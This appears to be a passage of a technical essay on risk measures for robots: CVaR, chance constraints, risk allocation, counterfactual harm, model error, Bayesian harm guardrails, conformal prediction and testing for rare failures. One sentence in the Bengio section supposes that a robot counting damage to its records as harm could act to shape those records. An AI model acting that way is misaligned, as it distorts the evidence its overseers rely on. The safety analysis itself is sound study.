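VaR fails only A4, but chance constraints are based on it. Suppose two robots each have an independent 4% chance of an accident that costs 1. At the 5% level, each robot needs a deposit of zero. Together they have a 7.8% chance of at least one accident, so the pair needs a deposit of 1. VaR also doesn't account for how bad the tail is. Majumdar and Pavone compare two plans with middling costs of 2 and 1.99. Each has a 20% chance of disaster, but the disaster is far worse under the second plan. A robot choosing by VaR at the 30% level would still pick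 the second plan, because its middling cost is 0.01 lower. Bank regulators moved from VaR to CVaR for market risk in 2014.

CVaR, expected cost and the worst case satisfy all six axioms. On the pavement, using CVaR leads the robot to creep, using expected cost leads it to pass, and using the worst case leads it to stop. The axioms therefore exclude some bad measures but don't determine which of the three actions to take. Majumdar and Pavone cite a theorem that every measure satisfying the axioms is a weighted average of CVaRs at different values of β. Someone still has to choose the weights, and Majumdar and Pavone suggest that a robot could learn them from the way people weigh risks in the same setting.

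Majumdar and Pavone's argument also starts from a strong assumption, A0, that all costs are in money. This suits property damage better than injuries. Axiom A6 is harder to accept when the costs are injuries, because it makes two plans equally risky whenever their total costs have the same distribution, regardless of who gets hurt. Majumdar and Pavone also have doubts about A4 and A5 for low-level movements. A humanoid robot can't keep its torso upright and its gaze steady as two separate tasks, so it's unclear what diversifying between them would mean.

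### From one step to a whole journey

A rule for one action can perform badly over many. If a robot takes 25 steps, each with an independent 10% chance of harm, the probability of at least one harm is

1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.93

If a robot takes 25 steps, each with a 10% risk of harm, every step meets a 10% limit but the whole journey has about a 93% chance of hurting someone. To keep the journey's risk at 10%, each step would need a risk of about 0.42%. Both figures assume that the risks are independent. If the only danger is a crooked laser mount that makes either all 25 steps harmful or none of them, the journey's risk is still 10%.

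Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, set the limit on the whole mission instead. If the mission limit is δ, the planner gives each of the T steps an allowance such that

δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T ≤ δ

By Boole's inequality, the computed risk of the mission is then at most δ. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) compares this *risk allocation* to dividing a limited resource. Each allowance determines a safety margin. In the corridor, where the standard deviation was 0.20 m, an allowance of 5% requires a margin of 0.33 m, and a twentieth of that allowance (0.25%) requires 0.56 m.

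Dividing the allowed risk equally among the steps of a plan wastes some of it. A racing driver who keeps the same distance from the wall all the way round gains nothing from being close to it on the straight, but could save time by being closer at the corners. The algorithm of Ono and Williams starts with equal shares and plans a path. Where the path stays clear of its safety margin, the step isn't using its full share, so the algorithm takes some of that share back. It divides this among the steps where the path touches the margin, then plans again. Each new plan is at least as good as the last, but the algorithm may not find the best possible division.

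They tested this on a simulated underwater vehicle that had to stay as close as possible to the seafloor of Monterey Bay over 20 steps, with a 5% limit on the risk of hitting it. An older method that spread the risk evenly kept the vehicle 99.3 metres up on average, with a real risk below 0.001%. Their algorithm lowered the average to 55.2 metres, with a risk of 3.7%. A third method, which used 20 random futures to plan, averaged 51.1 metres, but its 8.5% risk broke the limit. It also took eight minutes to plan 100 seconds of movement.

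The remaining gap between 3.7% and 5% comes from using Boole's inequality. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) points out that the inequality ignores correlations between steps. Dividing the risk in advance wastes more of the allowed risk. Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, note that the best division can change as the robot moves. Optimising the robot's reactions to future disturbances at the same time makes the calculation much harder, so they prepare a set of possible reactions beforehand and let the planner choose among them while it divides the risk.

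Ono and Williams prefer to limit the probability of failure rather than penalize failure, because they see no good way to weigh a lost vehicle against a scientific discovery. But the limit still implies a penalty. In separate work on path planning and on Mars and lunar landings, Ono adds a penalty for failure to the objective and searches for the value at which the plan meets the limit. The designer doesn't have to choose this value, but the plan still depends on it.

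A mission-wide limit also needs a definition of the mission. Many robots plan a few seconds ahead, carry out the first movement and plan again. If such a robot is allowed another 5% risk each time it replans, nothing limits its risk over the day. Older industries often use a target rate per hour of operation instead.

CVaR has a different problem with journeys. Suppose a robot has an equal chance of being sent down either of two streets, each with three equally likely outcomes. The harms are 12, 8 and 8 on one street and 14, 6 and 6 on the other. On either street, the worst two-thirds of outcomes average 10. Before the robot knows which street it will get, the worst two-thirds of the six possible outcomes are 14, 12, 8 and 8, which average 10.5. A robot with a limit of 10 would therefore refuse the trip, although it would accept either street once it knew which one it had. Majumdar and Pavone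 describe this kind of inconsistency and recommend applying the measure one step at a time, working backwards from the end of the journey. This removes the inconsistency, but they admit that the resulting number is harder to interpret.

### Is expected harm the right thing to minimise?

A good argument for minimising expected harm in every encounter is that it should keep a fleet's total harm about as low as possible. Over many independent encounters, the fleet's average harm per encounter settles close to the expected harm. Critics object to what this rule counts as harm and to the probabilities it uses.

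Expected harm counts rare crashes and multiplies them by their severity. Majumdar and Pavone's question, whether a passenger would be happy to hear that her car's average behaviour is not to crash, therefore isn't quite a fair objection to it. The harder problem is how to weigh one kind of injury against another. Over 100,000 encounters, passing at speed would break 300 bones, while creeping would break 100 and cause 30,000 bruises. A robot that minimises expected harm would pass at speed, breaking 200 more bones to avoid the bruises.

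Someone who finds that unacceptable can raise the score of a broken bone. With a score between 150 and 300, the robot creeps, and above 300 it stops. Raising the score is right if it was too low, but it doesn't help someone who thinks that no number of bruises can justify a death, because enough bruises will outweigh any finite score. An infinite score would make any chance of a death outweigh everything else, which brings back the technicians' trouble with the gamma field. Majumdar and Pavone warn that repeatedly adjusting the scores can become "cost function hacking" and produce irrational behaviour. CVaR gives more weight to the bad outcomes without changing the scores, but it still adds bruises to broken bones within the tail.

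Adding up harm also leaves out who bears it. The ethical trajectory planner of Geisslinger and colleagues, whose harm curve for cars appeared earlier, partly addresses this. Besides a path's total risk, it accounts for how unequally the risk falls on different road users, the harm to whoever would be worst off, and who is responsible for the danger. Suppose one path gives two people expected harms of 0.40 and 0, while another gives them 0.25 each. The first has the lower total, but if the planner adds w times the difference between the two people's harms, the scores are 0.40 + 0.40w and 0.50. For any w above 0.25, it takes the second path and accepts 25% more total harm. Sensor data can't determine w. A planner that compares only the people present also ignores risks it imposed on them earlier, such as when it brushed past one of them the day before.

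The most damaging objection for a working robot is that usable probabilities may not exist. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight separated risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson uses the term "tuxedo fallacy" for treating real decisions as if they had known odds, as in a casino. On the pavement, a small error in the estimate can change which action is better. If the true chance of a broken bone when passing is 0.005 instead of 0.003, passing has an expected harm of 0.50 and creeping becomes the better action. That error is much smaller than the tenfold error that two centimetres caused in the corridor.

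People also treat unknown odds differently from known ones. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. The first has 50 of each colour, and the second has an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. If they were choosing by probability alone, they would have to believe that red and black each have less than an even chance in the second urn, which is impossible. But an expected-harm rule treats a 0.3% risk measured over a million encounters the same as a 0.3% risk that an engineer guessed.

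One reply is that the robot has to do something, and even stopping relies on a guess about what the pedestrian will do. Chance constraints use the same probabilities, so they don't avoid the problem, and CVaR depends even more heavily on the unlikely outcomes, which are the hardest to estimate. CVaR does offer some protection against errors in the probabilities, because its value at 5% equals the highest expected harm that the robot would compute if each outcome could be up to 20 times as likely as the model implies. But an outcome that the designer left out has zero probability in the model, and multiplying by 20 leaves it at zero, so CVaR doesn't protect against it.

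### Fixed rules and frozen robots

Some designers would rather not use probabilities for safety at all. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a set of rules for driverless cars called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The rules cover things like following another car, cutting in and approaching places with a poor view. For a car following another, the minimum gap is

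d = max(0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B))

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car in front. The formula assumes that the car behind accelerates at a during its reaction time ρ, then brakes at b or harder, and that the car in front brakes no harder than B. If both drive at 20 m/s, with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the gap is

20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m

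As long as those limits hold, the car behind can't run into the car in front. An investigator can also check from a log whether a car kept 56.5 m away, whereas a single encounter can hardly confirm or refute a stated risk of 0.003. The best argument for fixed rules is that people can say in advance what the car must do and check afterwards whether it did.

The formula contains no probabilities, but choosing its limits involves a judgement about what is likely. Raising B from 8 to 10 m/s² increases the gap to 61.5 m. A designer who chooses 8 has decided that harder braking is either too rare to allow for or somebody else's responsibility. To set limits that no pedestrian could ever exceed, the designer would have to assume that anyone on the pavement might sprint into the road at any moment, and the car could then hardly move in a town.

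Too much caution makes a robot less useful under any of these rules. Majumdar and Pavone remark that a car whose goal was never to crash "would never leave the garage". Akella and colleagues describe a rescue robot that may find no path through the rubble to the people it came to help if it plans for the worst case. Dividing the underwater vehicle's risk allowance evenly had a milder effect, leaving the vehicle with a distant view of the seafloor it was supposed to map.

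In a crowd, a fixed limit on collision risk can cause what Trautman and Krause called the "freezing robot" problem in 2010. Suppose a planner has a 5% limit and each pedestrian adds an independent 1% chance of collision. The total is 4.9% with five pedestrians and 5.9% with six. In a dense crowd every path exceeds the limit, so the robot stops or takes a pointless detour. Trautman and Krause argued that better prediction of each pedestrian wouldn't be enough, because a packed crowd may have no gap wide enough for the robot until people make one. People make room for each other and can do the same for a robot, so the planner needs to predict how they and the robot will respond to one another. This lets the robot move again, but its safety then depends on people stepping aside.

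Designers often use stopping as the fallback when no plan is acceptable, but in the pavement table stopping has twice the expected harm of passing. Whether a robot that stops has *harmed* the person who trips over it depends on what the designer compares the accident with.

### Harm compared with what?

So far, every score has measured harm from a baseline in which the pedestrian is unhurt. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, let the designer choose a default action and compare outcomes with what would have happened under it. If action a leaves someone with wellbeing U(a), and the default action ā would have left her with U(ā), the harm is the expected value of

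max(0, U(ā) − U(a))

The benefit is the expected value of the same expression with the two terms swapped. Benefit minus harm equals the difference in expected wellbeing between the two actions.

With the default "the robot isn't there", the harms on the pavement are 0.30 for passing, 0.40 for creeping and 0.60 for stopping, as before. An engineer might instead make stopping the default. If what would happen under one action is independent of what would happen under another, passing then has a harm of about 0.298 and creeping about 0.381. Stopping, which had the highest harm, now has a harm of exactly zero because it is compared with itself, even though no probability of injury has changed.

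This matters if the robot gives harm special weight. Richens and colleagues observe that an agent maximising expected wellbeing will accept any added harm that comes with an equal added benefit. They propose subtracting an extra penalty of λ times the harm, where λ measures how averse to harm the agent should be. For their two medical treatments with equal survival rates, any positive λ favours the one that kills nobody who would otherwise have lived. But the penalty is only as reasonable as the default against which harm is measured. On the pavement, with stopping as the default, a λ of just over 1 makes the robot stop, even though stopping doubles the expected injury.

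It also depends on the robot's model of what would have happened otherwise. No experiment can check that model directly, because nobody can observe the same encounter both with and without the robot's action.

Simple counterfactual comparison has trouble with overdetermined harm. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) describe a military drone that mistakenly bombs a refugee camp when a nearby rebel group was about to kill everyone in it. The refugees would have died anyway, so by this comparison the bombing made nobody worse off. Most people would say that the drone harmed them. It did harm them under the causal account of Beckers and colleagues, because the bombing caused their deaths, even though the rebels would have killed them a little later. Richens and colleagues reply that a more detailed version of their measure, which follows the path from action to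 outcome, can handle such cases.

The causal account still needs a default level of wellbeing. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a driverless car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary car. Bob, who is in the driver's seat, needs ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. Hitting the stationary car would have injured him much more severely. If the default is his wellbeing after that crash, steering into the fence left him better off. If it is his wellbeing after an ordinary journey, the injury left him worse off, and the question is then whether the car caused that shortfall. Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved round the stationary car unhurt.

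Beckers and colleagues regard such disagreement as a strength of their definition, because it shows what the parties are arguing about. In their example, a hospital's scanning system is more accurate than doctors overall but misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares the death with what a human doctor would probably have found, while the hospital compares it with what could have happened under the best overall policy.

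A designer can at least record the choice of baseline. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) does this for software that narrows down the options for a human expert, using the expert working alone as the baseline. The software can therefore do harm only in cases the expert would have got right without it, and the designer sets a limit on how often that may happen on average. If nobody records the baseline, an observer can't reliably infer it from the machine's behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* proves that an observer can't work out from behaviour alone how harmful a system's decisions are according to its own model.

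## Allowing for an error in the model itself

Expected harm, chance constraints and CVaR all use probabilities from a model, and the model can be wrong. In the corridor, changing the shape of the error curve raised the calculated risk from 2.9 in ten million to about one in 950. One response is to estimate the chance of such a mistake and include it in the calculation.

### A one-in-a-billion risk from a fallible argument

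Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed this for catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and accidents in particle physics. When experts calculate that a disaster has a probability of one in a billion, they assume that their own argument is sound. Write X for the disaster and A for "the argument is sound". Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given that". The experts have supplied only P(X | A). Suppose their argument looks solid and has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. The formula also needs the probability of disaster if it is flawed, and Ord and colleagues use one in a thousand for that too:

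0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The result is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the experts' figure of one in a billion. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so calculating the experts' figure more precisely would barely change the result.

A flaw could also mean that the disaster is less likely than the experts thought. That is a fair objection when the calculated risk is 10%, but a risk of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. The correction also hardly affects large risks. In the corridor, suppose an engineer thinks there is a 1% chance that the errors follow Student's t distribution instead of a Gaussian. At the one-metre margin, the risk becomes

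0.99 × 0.00000029 + 0.01 × 0.0011 ≈ 0.000011

which is about 40 times the Gaussian figure. At the 0.40 m margin, the same doubt leaves the risk at 2.3%.

### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues looked first at retractions to judge whether one in a thousand is a reasonable estimate of the chance of a flaw. In a large database of biomedical papers, journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Journals don't retract every flawed paper, so the rate of serious flaws is probably higher still.

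"Probing the Improbable" found no reliable statistics on arithmetic mistakes in risk assessments, so it used error rates from other fields. Around 1–2% of drug administrations in hospitals involved a dosing error, even though staff had strong reasons to get the dose right. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were flawed, and audits of working spreadsheets found errors in around 88% of them.

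These figures don't all measure the same thing. Most of the flaws in the journals were rounding or copying mistakes, which would rarely turn a safe conclusion into an unsafe one. The figures suggest that the chance of a mistake in a long calculation is higher than one in a thousand, but they are weaker evidence about the chance of a mistake big enough to matter.

Ord and colleagues suggest estimating that chance separately for the theory, the model and the calculation. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The model failed in the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The bomb's designers understood the physics but left out the contribution of lithium-7, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, and the actual yield was 15. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years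 old was wrong because the theory of his day didn't include radioactivity. In a robot, the model is probably the weakest of the three, because it has to describe people.

Their closest example is a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven. It used an argument with about 30 steps to put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. A one in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one, which is far larger than the estimated risk. The argument did have a gap, because it relied on planets and stars having survived similar natural collisions, and observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare that is. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this only after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected limit was below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion still held. A flawed argument can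 still have a true conclusion, which is why the formula needs P(X | not A) as well as P(not A).

### The number nobody has

P(X | not A) is the hardest term in the formula to estimate. Ord and colleagues admit that people have "very little idea" what value to give it. If the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, the total probability could be anywhere from about one in a billion to about one in a thousand, depending on this guess.

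*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI risk with the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, gives a general reply to this sort of complaint. Risk managers often have to work with vague and disputed probabilities, and they can't avoid this by doing nothing, because that is also one of the options. The need to choose is a good reason to make a guess, but it doesn't make the guess more accurate.

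The formula is more useful for working backwards from an acceptable level of risk. Ord and colleagues did this for the Large Hadron Collider, where the feared disasters would have killed all 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, P(X | not A) × P(not A) must be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below about 0.15%, and someone would have to justify that figure.

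If a robot manufacturer claims a risk of about one in a billion but admits a one in a thousand chance that its analysis is flawed, it must also show that the risk would be no more than about one in a million if the analysis were wrong. It can't show this by improving the robot's predictions of pedestrians, because those predictions might themselves be wrong. Making the robot too light and slow to break a bone would come closer to showing it.

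A second argument can also help. If two arguments each establish the one in a billion figure, and each has an independent one in a thousand chance of being flawed, both are flawed only one time in a million. With the same one in a thousand chance of disaster in that case, the total is about two in a billion. Giddings and Mangano used backup arguments in their 2008 analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. In case the theory that black holes quickly evaporate was wrong, they had a second argument based on the black holes' electric charge and a third based on the survival of dense stars. But the arguments have to be independent. A robot that checks its camera with a laser still has only one argument if both systems rely on the assumption that the pedestrian will keep walking.

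*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano later spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, and objects that the chance of an error in such an estimate is far greater than the estimate itself. There are unlikely to be enough independent arguments to justify a probability that small.

Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not forbid every action, even though no argument is ever certain. Dropping a pencil, for example, has no plausible way of destroying the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. The same applies to a robot on a pavement. A worry that its model might be wrong counts equally against stopping and going, unless the worry is specific, such as that a child might be behind a parked van.

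Unlike colliders, robots in a fleet all share the same model, so a flaw affects all of them at once, which makes it both worse and easier to find. Suppose a fleet makes a million passes a day, and treat the one in a billion and the one in a thousand as injury rates per pass. The fleet then injures someone about every 1,000 days if the analysis is sound, and 1,000 people a day if it is flawed. The combined figure of one in a million per pass, or one injury a day, matches neither case. But the operator would discover a flaw that large within hours, which would be impossible if the flaw led a collider to destroy the Earth.

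### Judging by the most pessimistic plausible theory

"Not A" lumps together every way of being wrong. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead lists rival theories of the world, each with its own probability of harm. The paper compares this to a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally consistent with the evidence, where one unknown member is right. If the committee averages its predictions, the others may outweigh the correct one. If it always uses the highest prediction of harm, it can't underestimate the danger, because the correct prediction is never higher than the highest one.

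A single alarmist could then block every action, so the method first weights the theories by evidence. Each starts with a prior weight, which Bayes' rule updates as data come in. Suppose a robot ends up with these invented figures for passing a pedestrian:

| Theory | Weight after the evidence | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps walking | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| She slows down to read her phone | 0.09 | 0.02 |
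| She turns back towards the shop | 0.01 | 0.40 |

The weighted average is about 0.0067, which would satisfy a 1% limit. Under the pessimistic rule, the robot ranks the theories from highest weight to lowest and keeps a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. The robot then uses the highest probability of harm among the theories it has kept. With α = 0.5 it keeps only the first theory, and the risk is 0.001, which is within the limit. Lowering α to 0.05 adds the second theory and raises the risk to 0.02, and lowering it to 0.005 adds the third and raises the risk to 0.40, both of which exceed the limit.

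Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | theory) among the theories kept

for every action and at every time. The proof is short. When a theory is true, the evidence tends to support it, and the chance that its weight ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. As long as the weight stays above that level, it is also above α, so the rule keeps the theory. The highest prediction on the list then can't be lower than the true one.

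Another proven bound applies to data drawn independently from a fixed distribution. It uses the theory with the largest product of weight and probability of harm, which is the third theory in the table. The bound holds once there is enough data, but the proof doesn't establish how much is enough.

Both results assume that the true theory is on the list with a weight above zero. They also assume that the robot can calculate the weights exactly, which Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem. Adding theories makes it more likely that the true one is included, but the designer may then have to set α lower. If 1,000 theories start with equal weight and the designer wants 95% confidence, α must be below 0.00005. At that setting, the robot keeps theories that the evidence has almost ruled out, and any one of them can stop it from moving.

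### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated slot machine, or "bandit", with ten arms. Each arm has a random set of up to ten features, and a hidden list determines which features pay. An arm's average payout is the number of its features on that list, and individual payouts vary randomly around the average. If a single payout exceeds a threshold, set at about the average payout of the best arm, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The best-paying arms are therefore the most dangerous, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, and the agent starts by giving them equal weight.

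The experiment tested four guardrails, each in 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps. Each guardrail blocked any action whose estimated risk exceeded a limit. The first used the pessimistic rule with α. The second used the bound for independent data, although the data here weren't independent. The third used the weighted average, and the fourth was given the true list, which was hidden from the others.

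The pessimistic guardrail blocked almost every action when α was close to 0, so the agent rarely died but got little reward. When α was close to 1, it blocked very few actions and the agent died often. At values in between, it performed much like the weighted average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward. The guardrail based on independent data was about as restrictive as the pessimistic one at low α. Even the cheating guardrail allowed many deaths with a limit of 10% per step, because the risk accumulates over 25 steps.

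Bengio and colleagues separately compared the pessimistic estimates with the true risks. For actions whose true probability of harm was 0.5, the estimates were usually too low when α was high. Across all actions, the estimates were too high more often than the theorem required, but this was because of the safer actions.

Each hidden list starts with a weight of 1/1,024, so the theorem gives no safety guarantee once α is above about 0.001. The guarantee therefore covers only the most cautious settings, not those where the agent got more done. The test was also favourable, because the true list was always among the 1,024 candidates.

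### Theories that aren't on the list

Bayes' rule can't raise the weight of a theory that starts at zero, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. The same is true of a theory that nobody thought of. Bengio and colleagues note that when the true theory is missing and the data are independent, the weights settle on the available theories closest to it.

Suppose the robot in the corridor considers only Gaussian errors, with many possible standard deviations, while the real errors follow the t distribution. As data accumulate, the robot assigns more and more of its probability to the Gaussian with the correct standard deviation of 0.20 m, and soon even the most pessimistic theory that remains plausible is close to it. The robot becomes increasingly certain that the risk at the one-metre margin is 2.9 in ten million, when the real risk is about 3,700 times higher.

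Ord and colleagues suggest a check that could catch this error. If a model also predicts smaller, more common events, an engineer can compare those predictions with what happens. In 10,000 passes, the Gaussian model predicts about 14 in which the pedestrian ends up more than 0.60 m closer than expected, while the t distribution predicts about 66. None of those passes need involve a collision, so engineers could find the mistake without anyone being hurt. But the check works only if the dangerous events follow the same pattern as the minor ones, and it can't reveal a hazard that was absent from all 10,000 passes.

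Errors in recording harm cause a similar problem. If a robot learns about collisions from a bumper that misses light contacts, the theory "harm is whatever the bumper records" will fit the data better than the true theory does. Bengio and colleagues show that both theories will probably stay on the list until the first recording failure if α is small enough. A robot that counts damage to its own records as harm could then try to avoid causing that failure.

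Another error is possible because, in practice, a trained neural network would have to approximate the weights, and training might produce a network that systematically underestimates certain harms. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their predictor is "disinterested" because training never rewards it for what its predictions cause. They prove that the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with a similar training error, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share.

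They argue that R should be tiny, because causing serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In one illustration, a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot would have to make 10,000 errors, each with a probability of 1%, for serious harm to occur. If the errors were independent, the probability of making them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They are right to stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence, because a single gap in a network's training could produce thousands of such errors. Nobody can currently calculate C or R directly.

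This adds a reason to expect that the predictor won't distort its estimates to serve a goal, but the list must still include a correct theory. The 2026 proposal makes that requirement easier to meet by allowing any theory that can be written in language, mathematics or code, and favouring shorter ones. But if the shortest correct theory took 1,000 binary digits to write, its prior weight might be around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The 2024 rule would then need an α smaller than that, and would keep almost every theory imaginable.

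Bengio and colleagues also measure safety against the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would reach from the same data, and those probabilities could still be wrong. They leave open whether the data reveal the relevant hazards, and their result doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data. Their guardrail assumes that withholding a prediction is the cautious choice, but stopping isn't always cautious for a robot, because someone might trip over it.

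### Safety margins from past errors

*Conformal prediction* avoids listing theories. It uses the prediction system's record of mistakes to decide how much room to leave. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, describe the standard method. The engineer records N pedestrians whom the system hasn't seen before and, for each, notes the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions at any moment. She then sorts these N errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

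k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

where α is now the permitted failure rate. With 99 recorded pedestrians and α = 5%, k is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 0.8 m, the robot plans as though the next pedestrian could be anywhere within 0.8 m of her predicted path.

She has at least a 95% chance of staying within that distance if she is the same sort of pedestrian as the other 99. Her error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and 95 of those places are at or below the 95th. This holds for any shape of error curve, so there is no need to choose between a Gaussian and a t distribution. The 95% also applies to the whole predicted path, so the robot doesn't have to add up the risk at each moment.

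Even when conditions stay the same, the guarantee is only an average over pedestrians. If 5% of them are children, the margin could be too small for every child and the guarantee would still hold. It also doesn't limit how far someone strays in the remaining 5% of cases. The guarantee is also an average over the possible sets of recordings, and an unlucky set can give a margin that is too small for everyone who comes later. A stricter version limits the chance of that, but it needs at least 600 recordings for a 5% failure rate and 95% confidence in the recordings. Smaller failure rates also need more data. For a rate of 0.1%, the engineer needs at least 999 recordings. With fewer, k is larger than N and the margin is infinite.

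The ranking argument depends on *exchangeability*, which means that the order of the 100 pedestrians carries no information and the new one could have been any of them. A robot can break this condition by changing its own behaviour. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian crossing in front of a slow car. Recordings of such crossings don't show what she will do if the car accelerates. If the planner uses the recordings to justify driving faster, it changes the behaviour they describe.

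They change the plan in stages, collecting new recordings at each stage and adding an extra margin in proportion to the change. If pedestrians shift by at most 0.5 m for every 1 m/s change in the robot's speed, a change of 0.4 m/s adds 0.2 m to the margin. The engineer must know that limit and start with a margin that is already safe. The limit also assumes that people respond smoothly. Someone deciding whether to step off the kerb may wait when the robot travels at one speed and cross when it travels slightly slower, so a small change in the plan moves her by several metres.

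Conditions can also change independently of the robot, for example when traffic gets heavier or visibility drops. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) says the guarantees then "collapse". A robust version of conformal prediction works for any new conditions within a chosen distance of the old ones. For example, if no event's probability changes by more than 3 percentage points, the engineer can still guarantee 95% by aiming for 98% and using the 98th smallest error. If the probabilities could change by 5 points, no finite margin is enough to guarantee 95%.

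To keep the correction small, Rahaman and colleagues train a model to generate artificial pedestrian paths for the traffic density or visibility that the robot observes, and then calibrate on those paths. In a crowd simulator, this led to fewer safety violations than calibrating once on old data. The engineer still has to decide how far real paths could differ from the artificial ones, and can't determine this from old recordings. Adaptive methods adjust the margin as errors come in, but their guarantee holds only on average over time. A robot's margin could be too small throughout a rainy morning and too large on dry afternoons, and the guarantee would still hold.

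### Proving that the risk is small enough

*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) proposes proving a limit on a robot's overall failure rate instead of proving that the robot is safe in every possible scenario. Proofs that cover every scenario work for simple systems, but in complicated surroundings they take too much computing or make the robot too cautious, and nobody has proved that a driverless car will never crash. Testing in simulation is practical, but it may understate the risk.

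Their alternative is to prove that the average failure rate, over all the scenarios the robot will meet, is below a threshold θ. They mention 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft and 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects. Formal methods first identify a set of scenarios in which the robot provably never fails. For the scenarios outside that set, it is enough to show that

failure rate in simulation + sampling error + robot error + environment error < θ

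The sampling error comes from running a limited number of simulations. The robot error comes from differences between the simulated robot and the real one, and the environment error comes from the same kind of differences in the robot's surroundings.

Suppose θ is one in a million encounters, and everything except the environment error adds up to 0.4 in a million, leaving 0.6 in a million for the environment error. If one real encounter in a million involves something the simulator never generates, and the robot always fails when it happens, the environment error is about one in a million, which is too large for the proof to hold. Ruling this out requires knowing how often such encounters happen in the real world, which can't be learned from the simulator.

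He and colleagues acknowledge that the environment error is hard to measure. They suggest estimating how many times more likely each scenario is in reality than in the simulator. This ratio can't be calculated for a scenario that the simulator never produces, because it would require dividing by zero.

So a limit on the average failure rate still depends on an assumed distribution of scenarios. The dependence is weaker in two cases. Inside the formally verified set, it doesn't matter how often each scenario occurs. Where people react to the robot, the method of He and colleagues allows the designer to assume the worst behaviour within set limits instead of estimating its probability. Both cases still need a model of what can happen, since even a proof covering "every scenario" covers only those its model can describe. The inequality does at least have a separate term for the mismatch between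 the model and reality, so an engineer who leaves that term out is assuming that it is zero.

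## What testing can prove about rare failures

An engineer can test a model's predictions by running the real robot many times and counting the injuries. Counting doesn't require a theory of how pedestrians behave, and it includes injuries from hazards that nobody thought of, as long as they occur during the test. But the rarer injuries are, the more runs the engineer needs.

### The rule of three

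Suppose each pass has the same unknown probability p of injuring someone, and the passes are independent. The probability of n passes in a row without an injury is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineer wants a test that a robot with an injury probability of p or more would pass at most 5% of the time, so she needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms, n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The top of this fraction is about −3, and for small p the bottom is very close to −p, which leaves

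n ≈ 3/p

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a robot must make about 3,000 passes without injuring anyone to show with 95% confidence that its risk is below one in 1,000 per pass. Showing that the risk is below one in a million takes about three million. The 95% means that a robot whose risk was exactly at the limit would injure someone during the test about 95% of the time. It doesn't mean that a robot that injures no one during the test has a 95% chance of being safe.

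Even a robot ten times safer than the limit has about a one-in-four chance of injuring someone during the test and failing it. Allowing one injury raises the number of passes needed to about 4.7/p, and allowing two raises it to about 6.3/p.

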